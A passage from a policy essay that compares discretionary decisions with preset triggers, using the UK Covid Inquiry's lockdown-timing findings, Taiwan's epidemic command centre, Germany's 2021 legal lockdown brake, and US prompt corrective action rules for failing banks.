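A trigger based on confirmed cases might well have been late too, since testing missed most infections. Report 9, the study that Ferguson's group published on 16 March, simulated a trigger based on intensive care admissions, which the government did not adopt. In one version, restrictions began when 100 Covid-19 patients entered intensive care in a week and ended when the weekly number fell below 50. Hospitals are unlikely to miss patients that ill, but admissions lag behind infections, so the threshold would have had to be low.

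### What an earlier lockdown would have changed

The Inquiry found that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by 48%, or about 23,000. It also found that if the lighter measures of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter, or conceivably unnecessary. Hallett accepted that ministers had no choice by the time they ordered the lockdown on 23 March, but said it was "through their own acts and omissions that they had no choice".

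The 48% comes from Ferguson's evidence and a study by Knock and colleagues, also at Imperial College. They fitted a model of transmission to English data, including deaths, hospital admissions and antibody surveys, to estimate how quickly the virus had spread at each point. They then simulated the epidemic again with the fall in transmission moved a week earlier. Their central estimate was 25,600 deaths, with a 95% range from 15,900 to 38,400, against about 48,600 in the actual epidemic. The earlier fall could therefore plausibly have avoided between 10,000 and 33,000 deaths.

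The Inquiry's executive summary left out that range and said modelling had "established" the 48% figure. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Ed Humpherson, director general of the Office for Statistics Regulation, wrote that this wording could mislead the public about how certain the figure was. He also found that the Inquiry had misunderstood what the figure measured. The summary mentioned only the lockdown, but Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier.

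In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive. He pointed out that the main report was worded more cautiously, and that the study had not made clear that it accounted for the voluntary measures. He also said that Hallett had based her finding on all the evidence and used the model as an illustration. Humpherson had not questioned her conclusions about timing.

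The correction matters more than Connah's reply suggests. In the modelled scenario, people begin to keep their distance on 9 March and the lockdown starts on 16 March. If Johnson had ordered a lockdown on 16 March without that week of voluntary distancing, more people would already have caught the virus and the lockdown would probably have prevented fewer deaths. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate of the deaths prevented by taking every step a week earlier. That scenario is closer to a combination of the Inquiry's two findings than to the one finding the estimate was meant to support.

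Voluntary behaviour raises a harder problem. Social contact in Britain fell sharply during March 2020, as The Independent notes, and some of the fall came before the order to stay at home. The model accounts for this because it infers transmission from the course of the epidemic, not from the dates of laws. But it must assume that people would have changed their behaviour just as much a week earlier. Britain had reported five deaths by 9 March, 55 by 16 March and 335 by 23 March, and people may have complied partly because those numbers frightened them. No model fitted to the actual epidemic can show whether they would have complied as much when fewer people had died.

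Other critics reject the figure entirely. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. They were right about the wording of the summary, as Connah concedes in the letter. An article in UnHerd (2025) called the 48% "simply not credible", because the most comprehensive meta-analysis found that lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3% on average.

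The 3% and 48% figures measure different things. The meta-analysis averages the effect of lockdowns across many places, including some that locked down late or where people were already staying at home. The Imperial estimate covers one epidemic in its fastest phase and shifts the timing of both government orders and voluntary changes. Even if a lockdown order could add little to what people were already doing, a week's delay in the whole response could still cause many deaths.

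Simple arithmetic also suggests that the case for that week's importance does not depend on one model. At Ferguson's doubling time of 3.7 to 4.2 days, infections multiply by 3.2 to 3.7 in a week. If the whole response had come a week earlier and the epidemic had then declined in the same way, deaths would have fallen by around 70%, well above the study's 48%. But the arithmetic makes the same assumption about behaviour as the study, so it does not resolve the objection about compliance.

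The estimate also covers only Covid-19 deaths up to 1 July, so it leaves out later waves and the harm lockdowns did to schooling and other medical care.

The finding on lighter measures has no comparable number to support it, and Hallett words it more cautiously. The finding is plausible because a measure that only slightly reverses growth can be enough while infections are few. But even if earlier advice had prevented the March 2020 lockdown, people might have lived with milder restrictions for longer, as they did under the early, gentle policy in Svoboda and colleagues' simulations.

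### Autumn 2020

The second wave is a fairer test of discretion, because ministers could no longer say they hadn't known. They had been through one lockdown, they had far more tests, and scientists had predicted a second wave since early in the pandemic. They also had a good indicator in the Office for National Statistics survey, which tested a random sample of households and so avoided the biases of counting only people who came forward for testing. The survey estimated that about one person in 500 in England was infected in late September and one in 90 by the end of October.

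On 21 September SAGE advised the government to consider a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to reduce infections before they became unmanageable. Johnson instead asked people to work from home and closed pubs at 10 p.m. In October he introduced a system of regional tiers, hoping to spare the economy another national shutdown. Hallett thought neither the tiers nor the earlier "rule of six", a limit on the size of gatherings, was likely to work. Johnson announced a national lockdown on 31 October, and it began on 5 November, 45 days after SAGE's advice.

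In its executive summary, reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), the Inquiry blames weak restrictions and Johnson's "oscillation". It finds that he should have ordered a circuit breaker in late September or early October, which could have made the November lockdown shorter and less severe and might conceivably have prevented it. The circuit breaker could also have coincided with the half-term school holiday, as it did in Wales.

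This delay was more than six times as long as the disputed week in March, but infections were growing more slowly, doubling roughly every 15 days on the survey's figures. Slower growth gives leaders more time to act, but it also makes it easier for them to justify waiting another week.

The results of discretion also varied widely in the autumn, even though the four governments of the United Kingdom faced the same virus with similar advice. The Welsh government had advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, and began a two-week "firebreak" 18 days later. Hallett judged this too late to reduce transmission much. Ministers in Northern Ireland acted on 16 October, but for four weeks instead of the recommended six. They then extended the restrictions for a week, let them lapse for another, and brought them back for two more. Cases rose by 25% during the week without restrictions.

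Scotland's government imposed strict local measures quickly. Its cases grew more gradually, and it avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Hallett credits the speed of the response. But Scotland had also eased its first lockdown more slowly than England, so it may have started from a better position.

Experience did not help much that winter. All four UK governments continued with plans to relax the rules for Christmas while the more transmissible Alpha variant spread, and changed course only when infections reached a critical level. Another lockdown followed in January 2021.

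The exit from that lockdown went better. The government published a roadmap for England with four tests, covering vaccination, hospital admissions and new variants, and a minimum of five weeks between steps. Ministers still judged whether the tests were met, so the roadmap was a form of guided discretion. When the Delta variant spread, they postponed the last step from 21 June to 19 July. Delaying the end of existing restrictions is easier than imposing new ones, so the roadmap is weak evidence on whether published tests would have made ministers lock down sooner.

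### Taiwan's preparation

SARS, an earlier coronavirus, infected 346 people in Taiwan in 2003, and officials sealed a hospital in Taipei with patients and staff inside. The following year Taiwan opened the National Health Command Center, a permanent operations room for epidemics. Taiwan's Communicable Disease Control Act also lets the health ministry ask the cabinet to set up a Central Epidemic Command Center when the ministry judges an outbreak serious enough. This center coordinates the other ministries for the length of the outbreak.

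Taiwan had practice in opening command centres before Covid-19. It set one up for H7N9 bird flu in 2013 and another for the Zika virus in 2016, and neither disease caused a large outbreak there. These would count as false alarms in a trigger system, but they did little harm because opening a command centre commits a government to meetings and monitoring, not to closing shops.

On 31 December 2019 an official at Taiwan's disease control agency read warnings from doctors in Wuhan, reposted on a Taiwanese internet forum. The same day, health officers began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers. On 15 January the government made the new disease notifiable, and on 20 January it opened the command centre, a day before it confirmed its first case. It banned the export of surgical masks on 24 January and was rationing them by 6 February. In early February it also barred most visitors from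 mainland China and postponed the new school term by two weeks. On 19 March it closed the border to most foreigners.

Officials made almost all of these national decisions using their judgment at the time. No case count or WHO declaration triggered them, and most came before the WHO declared an emergency or within days of it. Leaders used their discretion to set rules, which then applied to each patient or traveller without a new decision. Once the ministry had made the disease notifiable, doctors had to report suspected cases. Once it had put a country on its list of risky places, everyone who arrived from there had to quarantine for 14 days.

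The legislature added to that discretion with a special law of 25 February, which allowed the commander to take whatever measures were necessary to control the disease. Some Taiwanese lawyers thought this power too vague.

Taiwan recorded seven deaths from Covid-19 in 2020 and never had a national lockdown. Britain, with nearly three times as many people, recorded more than 70,000. But after Taiwan's government shortened quarantine for airline crews in April 2021, an outbreak killed about 800 people in a few months. Few people in Taiwan had been vaccinated by then. The command centre was still open, but its leaders had mistakenly relaxed a rule that had been working.

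### What else differed

Taiwan differed from Britain in more than preparation. Many people in Taiwan remembered SARS, so masks and quarantine needed little explanation. Taiwanese officials distrusted Beijing's early reassurances. Almost everyone belonged to a single health insurance system, and by late January the authorities had linked its records to travel data so doctors could see where a patient had been.

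The virus also reached Britain by a different route. Genetic studies later found that travellers had brought it into the country more than 1,000 separate times in early 2020, mostly from Spain, France and Italy. Restrictions on arrivals from China, like those Taiwan imposed early on, would have missed nearly all of these cases. To keep the virus out, ministers would have had to restrict travel from Europe in February, when few governments saw European countries as a danger.

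Britain and Taiwan differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how many lives the command centre saved. The dates on which each government acted are better evidence of the centre's value. Taiwan took its first steps before anyone knew how dangerous the virus was. It could do so because those steps were cheap, easy to reverse and already familiar to the officials who carried them out. Britain had few such steps ready, so its ministers waited until the case for action was overwhelming, and by then only the most drastic measure would be enough.

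### The Inquiry's recommendations and the government's reply

Hallett's 19 recommendations, made in November 2025, cover the running of SAGE, clearer structures for emergency decisions, better public communication and cooperation between the four governments. She also listed lessons for future pandemic strategies, including planning for several scenarios, setting clear objectives and acting quickly. She thought governments should have planned from the outset how to impose and lift restrictions. But the areas she lists do not include a trigger for restrictions, such as the one Germany wrote into law in April 2021.

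Several of the recommendations limit ministers' discretion after they have decided to act. Hallett wants Parliament to debate and vote on emergency regulations before they take effect whenever possible, and otherwise within 21 days. She also recommends that regulations made under the urgent procedure expire after two months, and that ministers report to Parliament every two months on how they have used their powers. These safeguards let a government act first when it has to and make it easier to stop a measure that has gone on too long, but they put no pressure on ministers who have yet to act.

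The UK Government (2025) replied to the Inquiry's first report, on preparedness, in January 2025 and held a national pandemic exercise that autumn. It replied to the second report on 25 March 2026. In the foreword to that reply, the UK Government (2026) calls the pandemic the greatest challenge to the country's system of government in a generation and accepts that there are many lessons to learn from the mistakes. One recommendation it answers is to review the Civil Contingencies Act, whose urgency test was a reason against using it in March 2020.

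## Germany in 2021: a lockdown trigger written into law

In the spring of 2021 Germany tried almost the same lockdown trigger twice. In March the federal government and the 16 states agreed on it, but several states did not fully apply it. In April parliament made it law, and restrictions began within days in about 85% of districts. Because the main threshold stayed the same while its legal force changed, comparing the two attempts gives a rough test of what pre-commitment adds to a trigger.

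### The March agreement

Until then the states had decided most Covid-19 restrictions themselves, usually after a conference between Chancellor Angela Merkel and the state premiers. On 3 March the conference agreed to reopen the country in steps. New variants were spreading and infections had begun to rise again, so the leaders added an "emergency brake", according to the federal government's record of the meeting, *Videoschaltkonferenz der Bundeskanzlerin mit den Regierungschefinnen und Regierungschefs der Länder* (Bundesregierung, 2021). If a state or region reported a seven-day total of more than 100 new infections per 100,000 people on three consecutive days, the stricter rules of early March would return from the second working day afterwards.

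This trigger did not pre-commit the states to act. The conference could not make law, so the brake took effect only in states that wrote it into their own regulations, and a premier who chose not to do so risked little more than criticism.

By the next conference, on 22 March, infections were growing exponentially. The leaders warned that hospitals would probably run out of capacity in April without new measures, according to the Bundesregierung's *Videokonferenz der Bundeskanzlerin mit den Regierungschefinnen und Regierungschefs der Länder* (2021). They agreed that states must apply the brake consistently and that there should be no further reopening during exponential growth, even below 100. But they left gaps by listing curfews and tighter contact limits only as examples of further steps for districts above 100, and by letting states run pilot projects in selected regions that opened parts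 of public life to people with a negative test.

### Which states departed from it

Hamburg applied the brake on 20 March, as the agreement required, after several days above 100. It limited each household to meeting one outsider and later added a curfew from 9 p.m.

North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, promised to apply the brake "one-to-one" from 29 March. But its premier, Armin Laschet, let two households of up to five people meet over Easter and rejected curfews as "no solution", according to The Local's *This is how the major German states are implementing the new lockdown*. The state government's table (Land NRW, 2021) includes a "test option" for districts above 100, with which the state tried to use rapid tests to keep more places open.

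In Brandenburg the infection rate rose from 79.9 to 145.5 in two weeks in late March, a doubling time of about 16 days. One of its districts introduced the brake on 2 April, but Gemeinde Rüdersdorf told residents in *Emergency brake comes into force in MOL on 2 April* (2021) that the brake was "suspended, so to speak" over the Easter holidays. Brandenburg did not impose a curfew in districts with rates above 100 until 19 April. Even then, it closed nurseries and moved primary schools to remote teaching only where rates were above 200 (Landesregierung Brandenburg, *Schärfere Notbremse gilt in Brandenburg schon ab Montag*, 2021).

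Berlin also refused to return to a hard shutdown. The health minister, Jens Spahn, implicitly criticised the city for this on 26 March, according to the press report *Berlin refuses to go back into hard shutdown despite high infection rate* (2021). Saarland planned to open leisure, sports and entertainment venues across the whole state after Easter to anyone with a negative test, although the agreement allowed such openings only in selected regions.

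Some states departed from the agreement's purpose because they thought testing could replace closures, and some because they disliked curfews. Easter also made limits on family visits unpopular. The agreement's vague wording let premiers claim they were still following it.

State governments could make a trigger work by giving it legal force themselves, as Bavaria did when it put the brake into its own regulations. According to Stadt Bamberg's *Erneut „Notbremse“ ab 17. April* (2021), the city's rate was 112.4 on 13 April, 121.5 on 14 April and 122.8 on 15 April. Stricter contact rules and a night curfew therefore returned on 17 April, and the city only had to announce them.

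On 28 March Merkel complained on television that some states were acting but "others are not yet doing it", as Business Recorder's *Merkel urges errant German states to stick to virus plan* reported. She said she would consider taking powers from the states if they did nothing, according to the Duitsland Instituut's *Merkel roept deelstaten op tot strenge maatregelen* (2021). The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2021), parliament's research service, later attributed the federal law to the states' failure to apply the brake consistently.

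### How the law worked

The cabinet approved the bill on 13 April and the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed it on 21 April. The upper house, which represents the states, discussed it the next day, but the law did not need its consent. The Bundestag's *Viertes Gesetz zum Schutz der Bevölkerung bei einer epidemischen Lage* (2021) took effect on 23 April.

The indicator was each district's number of new infections per 100,000 people over seven days, as published by the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency. If the rate exceeded a threshold on three consecutive days, the measures began two days later. A district above 100 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday therefore had restrictions from Friday.

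| Rate exceeded | Main measures |
|---|---|
| 100 | A household may meet one other person. A curfew runs from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Restaurants, cultural venues and leisure facilities close. Non-essential shops need appointments and negative tests. Schools teach in alternating groups. |
| 150 | Non-essential shops may only hand over goods ordered in advance. |
| 165 | Schools and universities stop teaching in person and nurseries close, though states may exempt final-year classes and special schools and offer emergency childcare. |

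These measures applied directly, without a state regulation or an official's decision. Local authorities only announced the date. The restrictions ended on the second day after the rate had stayed below the threshold for five consecutive working days, and the same rule applied separately to the thresholds of 150 and 165. Lifting restrictions required a longer count than imposing them, which made it harder for a district near a threshold to switch repeatedly between rules.

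States could be stricter but not more lenient, so the law set a minimum, which suits a government inclined to delay. The federal government could grant exemptions or add measures, but only with the consent of both houses. The arrangement was to expire no later than 30 June 2021.

The federal health ministry's *FAQ on the new Protection against Infections Act* (2021) explains that the threshold of 100 was double an existing legal threshold of 50, and that health offices could no longer trace contacts effectively above 100. It gives no such reason for the threshold of 165, which was almost exactly the national rate when the law took effect.

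The three-day count added little delay. At Brandenburg's March growth rate, infections would rise by about a fifth in the four days between the first day above 100 and the start of restrictions. The indicator itself added more delay, because infected people were counted only after they had developed symptoms or taken a test, and the seven-day total smoothed out sudden changes.

### The first day

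Restrictions began on Saturday 24 April, because the law counted the three days before it took effect. On 23 April, 351 of 412 areas were above 100, according to the DStGB's *Faktenblatt Corona*, a fact sheet from the association of German towns and municipalities. That count lists Berlin's 12 boroughs separately, but the law treated Berlin as one district. Counted the law's way, between 340 and 351 of 401 districts were above the threshold that day, or about 85%. The number under restrictions may have differed slightly, since a district had to exceed 100 on all three days.

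Bamberg was one of the exceptions. The Bayerisches Ministerialblatt (2021), Bavaria's official gazette, lists it among the districts that had not stayed above 100 from 20 to 22 April. Bavaria's own rules continued to apply there.

The contrast with March is strong evidence that giving the trigger legal force made it more reliable. Restrictions could now take effect without states having to adopt them first. The comparison is imperfect because infections were higher by late April and the law's measures were harsher than those in the agreement. But these differences alone would not have taken the decision away from reluctant premiers.

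### Was it advance planning?

The law in effect ordered an immediate lockdown in most of Germany, because the rate there had already passed 100 when parliament voted. On 13 April, Merkel called the nationwide brake overdue in a government press release reposted by Verbandsgemeinde Hagenbach, a local authority.

The leaders had chosen the threshold of 100 before the law, on 3 March, when the national rate was still well below it. Their agreement was therefore an advance plan, but it did not pre-commit them to act, and 33 days passed between the decision of 22 March and the first restrictions under the law. If infections had kept doubling every 16 days, they would have quadrupled in that time. Growth slowed around Easter instead, so the delay did much less harm than it could have.

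The law did set some decisions in advance. Düsseldorf, for example, came under the measures triggered at 100 on 24 April and those triggered at 150 a day later, as Ddorf-Aktuell's *Die "Bundesnotbremse" startet bereits am Samstag um 0 Uhr* (2021) reported. Every restricted district also knew the condition for reopening. But probably few districts crossed 100 for the first time, since infections soon fell. By 30 April the number of areas below 100 had risen from 61 to 86, according to the DStGB's *Faktenblatt Corona*.

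The German law also involved one level of government binding another, rather than a leader binding herself against future temptation. Merkel and the Bundestag majority wanted stricter measures immediately, and the law forced reluctant states to adopt them. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a government will commit itself before a crisis.

### Did the law reduce infections?

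The evidence on infections is weaker. *Effectiveness of extended shutdown measures during the ´Bundesnotbremse´* compared the daily growth of reported infections in the 16 states across six age groups and three periods. Infections grew quickly from 17 to 29 March and more slowly from 29 March to 24 April. From 24 April to 14 May they fell in every age group, and the states' growth rates became much more alike.

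A simple before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the law's effect, because other things changed too and growth had begun to slow about three weeks before the law. School holidays, local restrictions and people's own caution may all have contributed. The national rate fell from 164.0 on 23 April to 160.6 on 28 April, according to the DStGB's *Faktenblatt Corona*, and to 153.4 on 30 April. Most people in those figures had caught the virus before the restrictions began, so the epidemic had probably peaked without the restrictions.

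Some of that early fall may still have come from similar measures, such as the curfew Brandenburg introduced five days before the federal one. People may also have changed their behaviour during the April debate because they expected a lockdown, and comparing dates cannot separate that effect from ordinary fear of the virus.

According to the evaluation, April and May were unusually cold and wet, so better weather is unlikely to have caused the decline. Vaccination cannot easily explain it either, because infections also fell sharply among people aged 15 to 59, few of whom had been vaccinated.

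Comparing states is more informative. Before 24 April, infections grew faster in states with moderate contact rules than in states with strict ones, and afterwards they fell at similar rates in both groups. The growth rate therefore dropped more in the states with moderate rules, as one would expect if the law made a difference. But this is evidence only that the law caused the extra drop in those states. The drop that both groups shared could have had another cause.

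Hamburg had imposed strict rules and a curfew about three weeks before the law began, and the evaluation found no significant further change there afterwards (p = 0.98). This fits the view that the restrictions made a difference and that Hamburg already had most of them. But Hamburg is only one city, and a non-significant result does not prove that the law had no effect there.

None of this separates the effects of the individual measures. The effect of school closures is the most doubtful. When German states closed schools at different times for the summer and autumn holidays of 2020, the closures did not significantly reduce infections among children or older people. That finding may not apply to April 2021, when the more transmissible Alpha variant was spreading, but it gives little support for closing schools at the 165 threshold.

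### One number for every district

Reinhard Sager, president of the association of rural districts, complained that states could no longer respond as flexibly to local conditions, according to The Local. Manuela Schwesig, premier of Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, feared that a "constant back and forth" in the rules would unsettle people. Hesse's premier, Volker Bouffier, thought the law was legally vulnerable and impractical.

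The same rate can mean different things in different places. In a district of 50,000 people, 100 per 100,000 is only 50 infections in a week, so a single outbreak at a factory could close every restaurant. Such an outbreak may be much easier to contain than 50 unconnected infections. The rate also depends on testing, because a town that tests more people finds more infections and may cross the threshold sooner than a neighbour with the same epidemic.

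The federal brake ended an experiment in Tübingen, a university town in the southwest, as Eurocities' *Back in lockdown* (2021) reported. For six weeks the town had let people with a same-day negative test use its shops, cinemas and theatres, while the university hospital monitored the results. If the scheme was working, the law stopped a useful alternative to lockdown and prevented other towns from learning more about it.

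But local flexibility had also weakened the March agreement. Testing schemes and pilot projects gave premiers plausible reasons to stay open, and a federal rule with similar exceptions might have failed too. Olaf Scholz, then finance minister, argued in the Bundesregierung's *Nationwide emergency brake passed* (2021) that something had to happen above an incidence of 100 "everywhere in Germany". As a compromise, the law could have exempted a few pilot towns chosen beforehand and let an outside body end each exemption.

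### The Constitutional Court

Opponents challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court, which refused in May to suspend the curfew while it considered their complaints. The court rejected the main complaints in two decisions dated 19 November and published on 30 November, five months after the brake expired.

The first decision upheld the contact limits and curfews. The court gave parliament considerable room to judge an uncertain danger and accepted its use of the seven-day infection rate. It also held that parliament could impose a curfew by statute, without leaving the order to an official. But it said comprehensive curfews were permissible only in extreme danger.

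The second decision upheld the school closures but recognised for the first time that children have a constitutional right to schooling. In both cases the judges considered whether parliament had acted reasonably on what it knew in April, not whether each measure had worked. The law they approved was short-lived, and they might not accept a permanent trigger for curfews.

### When an indicator ages

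A threshold of 100 corresponds to the same number of patients only while the share of infections that cause severe illness stays the same. Vaccination was already changing that share in March. According to the agreement of 3 March, the same number of infections would put much less strain on hospitals once the oldest people had been vaccinated.

By 22 March the leaders were more cautious. They noted that Alpha was deadlier than the earlier virus and that younger patients stayed longer in intensive care. Hospitals could now cope with a higher infection rate, but exponential growth would take them to that higher limit only a little later. For example, if infections double every 16 days and vaccination lets hospitals cope with 50% more of them, the country gains only about nine days. Vaccination therefore justified raising the threshold eventually, but not ignoring it in March.

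The expiry date limited the damage an outdated threshold could do, because parliament had to decide again by the summer, when many more people had been vaccinated. The law still contained older thresholds of 35 and 50 to guide which measures states should order, according to an expert statement by the law professor Wollenschläger on a later bill to change the indicators. In September 2021 parliament made hospital admissions the main indicator instead.

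Hospital admissions had become a better measure of harm than infections, although they rise after infections do. In Brandenburg later that year, the infection rate was 42.6, above the old threshold of 35 and up from 24.2 three weeks earlier. But only 16 Covid-19 patients were in intensive care, occupying 1.5% of the available beds, according to Niederlausitz aktuell.

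## Failing banks: capital triggers and decisions over a weekend

Germany's lockdown trigger lasted about ten weeks, but the United States has had a trigger for failing banks for more than 30 years, and hundreds of banks have set it off. The trigger depends on a bank's *capital*, which is roughly what the owners would have left if the bank sold its assets at the values in its accounts and repaid everything it owed. Losses use up capital first, and once it is gone, further losses fall on depositors or on the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures most of their money.

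### Forbearance in the 1980s

American savings institutions, or thrifts, traditionally made fixed-rate mortgages for up to 30 years. When interest rates soared around 1980, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned, and became insolvent. Regulators let many of them stay open, a practice called *forbearance*, because they hoped rates would fall and because the thrifts' insurance fund had too little money to repay depositors at every insolvent thrift.

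Supervisors can also have less respectable reasons for waiting. Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2022) say forbearance may be a gamble by regulators, who may be worried about their careers, under political pressure or trying to spread the cost over several years.

The owners of an insolvent bank also have a reason to gamble. Suppose a bank has assets worth 95 and owes its depositors 100. If it closes now, the insurer loses 5 and the owners get nothing. If it stays open and makes an even bet of 20, it ends up with assets of 115 or 75. The owners keep 15 if they win, and the insurer loses 25 if they lose. The bet raises the insurer's expected loss from 5 to 12.5. Insured depositors have little reason to withdraw their money, so nobody outside the bank except the regulator stops the bet.

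Between 1980 and 1994, 1,617 banks and 1,295 thrifts closed or needed financial help, at a cost of $197.6 billion, according to the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011). Delay by regulators accounts for only part of that cost, since many of these institutions would have failed at great expense under any regulator. The Treasury concluded in 1991 that it was difficult, if not impossible, to determine whether regulators had delayed inappropriately.

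Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), was more critical. Its *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards and found that regulators could and should have taken stronger action with 37 of them. Regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with banks. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers to deal with a shortage of capital. But regulators may have used those powers on banks that were easier to save, so the comparison does not prove that the powers caused the improvement.

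The GAO proposed a series of "tripwires". The first would target unsafe practices at banks that still looked healthy, because by the time capital fell short it was often too late. Regulators objected that nobody could reduce the quality of a bank's management to a number, and that they needed to consider each bank's circumstances.

In December 1991 Congress made certain steps mandatory when a bank's capital fell below set levels. It also told regulators to write numerical standards for asset quality and earnings, which tend to show trouble earlier than capital does. Congress dropped the requirement for these numerical standards in 1994 because it was concerned about the burden on banks, and regulators issued broad guidelines instead. Only low capital still triggered mandatory steps, and regulators had to judge when to act on the earlier signs.

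### Prompt corrective action

The surviving rule is called *prompt corrective action*. It places every insured bank in one of five categories. eCFR's *Capital measures and capital category definitions*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, gives these thresholds for banks that the Federal Reserve supervises:

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio |
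|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | below 8% | below 6% | below 4.5% | below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | below 6% | below 4% | below 3% | below 3% |

A bank is critically undercapitalised if its tangible equity, the most solid part of its capital, is 2% or less of its total assets.

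The first three ratios compare different kinds of capital with risk-weighted assets, a total in which a safe government bond counts for much less than a business loan. Common equity is the strictest definition of capital, and total capital is the broadest. The leverage ratio compares Tier 1 capital with the bank's assets without weighting them for risk. A bank has to pass every test to stay in the top two categories. In the 2008 crisis the Tier 1 thresholds were lower, at 6%, 4%, 4% and 3%, and there was no separate test for common equity.

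The U.S. Code sets harsher consequences for each step down. No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised. An undercapitalised bank generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and it may not expand until the regulator accepts the plan. Any parent company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to 5% of the bank's assets.

When a bank becomes significantly undercapitalised, or fails to produce an acceptable plan, the regulator must take at least one measure from a list that includes dismissing directors and making the bank shrink. The law presumes that the regulator will order the bank to sell new shares or merge, and will limit the interest it pays on deposits. The regulator may omit these steps if it thinks they would not help.

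Within 90 days of a bank becoming critically undercapitalised, the regulator must appoint a receiver or conservator to take it over. The regulator can choose another course only if the FDIC agrees and the regulator records why that course would be better. This exception expires after another 90 days unless the regulator makes a new determination. The requirements for an exception later become stricter. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised, on average, during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the category, it must go into receivership unless the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable and other conditions are met.

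A hypothetical bank has assets of $1,000 million, risk-weighted assets of $750 million and $80 million of capital, all of it common equity. It owes depositors the other $920 million. For simplicity, each loss reduces its capital, assets and risk-weighted assets by the same amount.

| Losses so far | Capital left | Risk-based ratio | Capital as a share of all assets | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
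| $0 | $80m | 10.7% | 8.0% | Well capitalised |
| $15m | $65m | 8.8% | 6.6% | Adequately capitalised |
| $30m | $50m | 6.9% | 5.2% | Undercapitalised |
| $45m | $35m | 5.0% | 3.7% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| $65m | $15m | 2.2% | 1.6% | Critically undercapitalised |

The bank has to write its restoration plan at $30 million of losses, the regulator has to intervene at $45 million, and the 90 days begin at $65 million. By then, losses equal to 6.5% of the bank's original assets have taken it from the best category to the worst. If it reports all the losses in the same quarter, it skips the stages in between.

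### What happened in the crisis

The rule had its first severe test after 2007. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) tracked every bank that fell below the minimum between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these 569 banks, 270 failed. Another 25 banks failed without first setting off the trigger.

The trigger fired before 92% of the failures, but it usually fired late. Nearly half of those 270 banks failed after two quarters or less below the capital minimum, and two-fifths were already in one of the two worst capital categories when the process began. All 270 caused losses to the insurance fund, with a median loss of 27.7% of the bank's assets. The median was almost the same, at 29.1%, for banks that failed without setting off the trigger. After allowing for differences in the banks' condition, the GAO found that losses were one to three percentage points lower where the trigger had fired, a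 difference small enough to be due to chance.

False alarms were rare. Of the 299 banks that set off the trigger and survived, 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period and 46 had merged or wound up at little or no cost to the fund. Only 30 had recovered, and some of those may have recovered because of the rule. A trigger with so few false alarms and so many expensive failures is probably set too low.

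*Did the Financial Reforms of the Early 1990s Fail?* (Balla, Prescott and Walter, 2015) compares the banks that failed in 1986–1992, before the rule, with those that failed in 2007–2013. Its main analysis excludes the largest and newest banks. In the earlier period, the average failed bank's capital was about −1.5% of its assets in the quarter before it closed, so regulators were keeping banks open after they were insolvent even on paper. In the later period, the average was about +1.5%.

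This is the best evidence that the rule shortened delay. The inspectors general also found that regulators closed critically undercapitalised banks promptly. Regulators told the GAO that the rule had other benefits. State officials could point to it when politicians or bankers pressed them to leave a bank open. The 90-day period let potential buyers inspect a bank before it closed, which led to higher bids. Many banks also held extra capital to stay well away from the thresholds. Balla and colleagues think the rule and higher capital together helped reduce the number of failures.

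Yet the FDIC's losses rose from about 14% of failed banks' assets in the earlier period to about 24% in the later one. Neither the banks' balance sheets nor local economic conditions explained the increase. The government also supported banks in many other ways after 2007, so the comparison cannot isolate the rule's effect, but it does show that failures were still expensive despite earlier closure.

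### Why capital falls last

A bank's capital starts to fall long after the bank makes the loans that endanger it. Suppose a bank lends heavily to housebuilders during a boom. At first the loans bring in fees and interest, and the bank looks unusually successful. Then sales slow and some builders miss payments. The bank waits to see whether they catch up, and later sets money aside for the losses it expects. These provisions first reduce its profits, and its capital falls only when they exceed its other earnings. The regulator sees a capital ratio below the threshold only after the quarter ends and the bank reports its results.

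Bankers also have some control over how quickly this happens, because they help decide when a loan has gone bad and how much it is still worth. Balla and colleagues found that banks were more likely to fail, and cost the FDIC more when they did, if they had counted more interest as income before receiving it. A trigger based on reported capital gives a struggling bank another reason to delay reporting its losses.

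Raising the threshold does little about losses that the accounts leave out. In a crisis, a failed bank's assets typically sell for 75% to 85% of their stated value, according to Balla and colleagues. If the invented bank's assets sell for 80% of their stated value, closing it at the last stage will raise $748 million against debts of $920 million, a shortfall of $172 million. If the regulator had closed it two stages earlier, when it was merely undercapitalised, and the accounts already overstated the assets by as much, the shortfall would still have been $144 million.

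The GAO found that other measures, such as loans in arrears, reliance on unstable funding and concentration in one kind of lending, gave earlier warning, one to two years ahead. In early 2008 its model put the chance of failure within a year at about 20% for the banks that later failed without setting off the capital trigger, compared with 3% for healthy banks.

Supervisors already had much of this information. They had put 82.5% of the failed banks in one sample on a watch list within the two years before failure, typically 631 days ahead. But among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action, other than orders under the capital rule, until the last 180 days. That share fell to about 22% for later failures, so supervisors learned during the crisis. Even so, when using their discretion, they had acted late at many of the same banks where the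 trigger was late, despite having much better information.

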